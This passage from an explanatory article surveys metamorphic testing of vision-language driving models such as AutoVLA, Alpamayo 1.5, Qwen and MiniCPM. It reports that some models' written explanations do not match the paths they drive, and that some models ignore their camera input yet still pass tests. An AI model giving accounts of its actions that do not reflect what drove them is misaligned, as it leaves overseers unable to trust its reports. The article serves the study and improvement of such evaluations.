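AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text than to wrong text. Alpamayo 1.5, which differs from Alpamayo-R1 mainly in its added reinforcement learning, responded to the text's meaning. But even changing the decision in the text moved its path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did, so the text is a poor record of why the car moved.

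Manalu and colleagues also compared each model's unedited text with its own path. When AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 cases. Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 cases, so its text predicted the direction no better than chance. The measure can count small manoeuvres as mismatches even when the text is right, because a car that moves left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of its original heading.

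### Changes that expose an ignored image

A model that ignores its cameras can pass every test in which the output should stay the same, as with the fog scores in RoboDriveBench. Tests that reword questions have a similar weakness, since most of the models that Gangisetty and colleagues tested handled reworded questions but not negated ones.

To catch an ignored image, the tester needs a change that should alter the action. de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, compared several. They gave general-purpose vision-language models simple top-down pictures of a road and asked them to choose between stopping, slowing, going straight, moving left and moving right. The table shows how often three of the models chose the same action as they had for the original picture:

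| Second picture | Qwen2.5-VL 72B | MiniCPM-V 4.5 | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same one again | 98% | 100% | 21% |
| Blank grey | 40% | 0% | 23% |
| One from a different kind of scene | 33% | 99% | 21% |

MiniCPM always stopped when the picture was blank, so it would pass a blank-image test perfectly. But it chose to slow down for 142 of the 144 real pictures, whatever they contained, which swapping in a different scene exposes. Kimi-K3 changed its answer for 77% of the blank pictures, but it did so slightly more often when the same picture was repeated. Its answers were close to random, which a test without the repeated picture would have missed.

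Another test mirrors the road, which should change "left" to "right". Qwen did not swap direction in any of the 50 cases where it had chosen "left". It did use the picture to judge distance, since it stopped for near obstacles and slowed for more distant ones. A small conventional program swapped directions correctly every time and measured the gap to the car ahead to within 9 centimetres, so the pictures contained enough information for both tasks.

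The same study shows why a good driving score can't replace such tests. In the simulator, a policy that always chose "slow" covered 514 metres on average and crashed in 3% of drives. A scripted controller that knew the exact positions of the other cars covered 445 metres and crashed in 38%. The scripted controller was weak, but a model could still beat it while ignoring its inputs.

### Removing a pedestrian

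In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic version using real camera frames and six published driving models, including Alpamayo 1.5, SimLingo and one that also uses lidar. In one test they deleted a pedestrian near the car's path, and in another they darkened the image to resemble night. Deleting a pedestrian who is in the way should change the car's plan, while darkening the image should hardly affect it.

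The models did the reverse, as removing the pedestrian moved their plans only 23% to 47% as far as the darkening did. In 787 cases, the plan made without them would have passed within a metre of the pedestrian. Putting the pedestrian back produced a clear avoiding response in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). To count as clear, a response had to shift the plan by an average of at least half a metre over 2.5 seconds and add at least half a metre of clearance. This was a low threshold, since braking at a gentle 1 m/s² would shift the plan by about a metre.

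Part of this may come from the set-up. The recorded car was standing still in most of the scenes, so Yang and colleagues told the models that it was moving at 4 or 8 m/s. Models that take several frames therefore received images from a stationary car and a speed that contradicted them. The plans were also open-loop, so no model could react late. A model that responded to pedestrians only when the rest of its input made sense would do badly in this test and better on the road.

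### Odd pictures, wrong rules and missing scenes

Image editing can introduce flaws, such as blur, that make a driving network misbehave, so the intended change may not be the cause of a failure. When AutoMT's image editor added pedestrians to one scene, it also removed some trees, and drivers described another clip as blurry and unnaturally smooth. Fewer than half of AutoMT's edited scenes passed its own validity checks, mostly because the editor hadn't made the requested change.

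Yang and colleagues measured this effect. A separate detector found the pedestrian in every original frame and in 8.5% of the frames after deletion. They also ran the same editing software on patches of empty road, where it should have changed nothing. The plans still moved 5% to 17% as much as they did when it removed a pedestrian. This control takes little extra work and would suit most tests of this kind.

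The relations can be wrong too. One of AutoMT's required a car to slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears, which is unreasonable if it is already driving at 40. Another required a car to keep its current speed when a light turns green, which would leave a stationary car at the junction. AutoMT tries to avoid such cases by matching each relation to a suitable scene. A relation can also be too weak. In one test, the software added a red light and the network slowed without stopping. This met the relation's requirement, but drivers who watched the clip found the response unsatisfactory.

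That weakness is relevant to the Waymo recalls. One of AutoMT's relations adds a school bus with flashing lights and requires the car to slow down. A Waymo car that slowed for the bus and then drove past it would have passed this test, especially in a one-second clip. A relation requiring the car to stay stopped until the lights go off would have caught the mistake, but only if someone wrote it and the simulation ran long enough for the car to move off.
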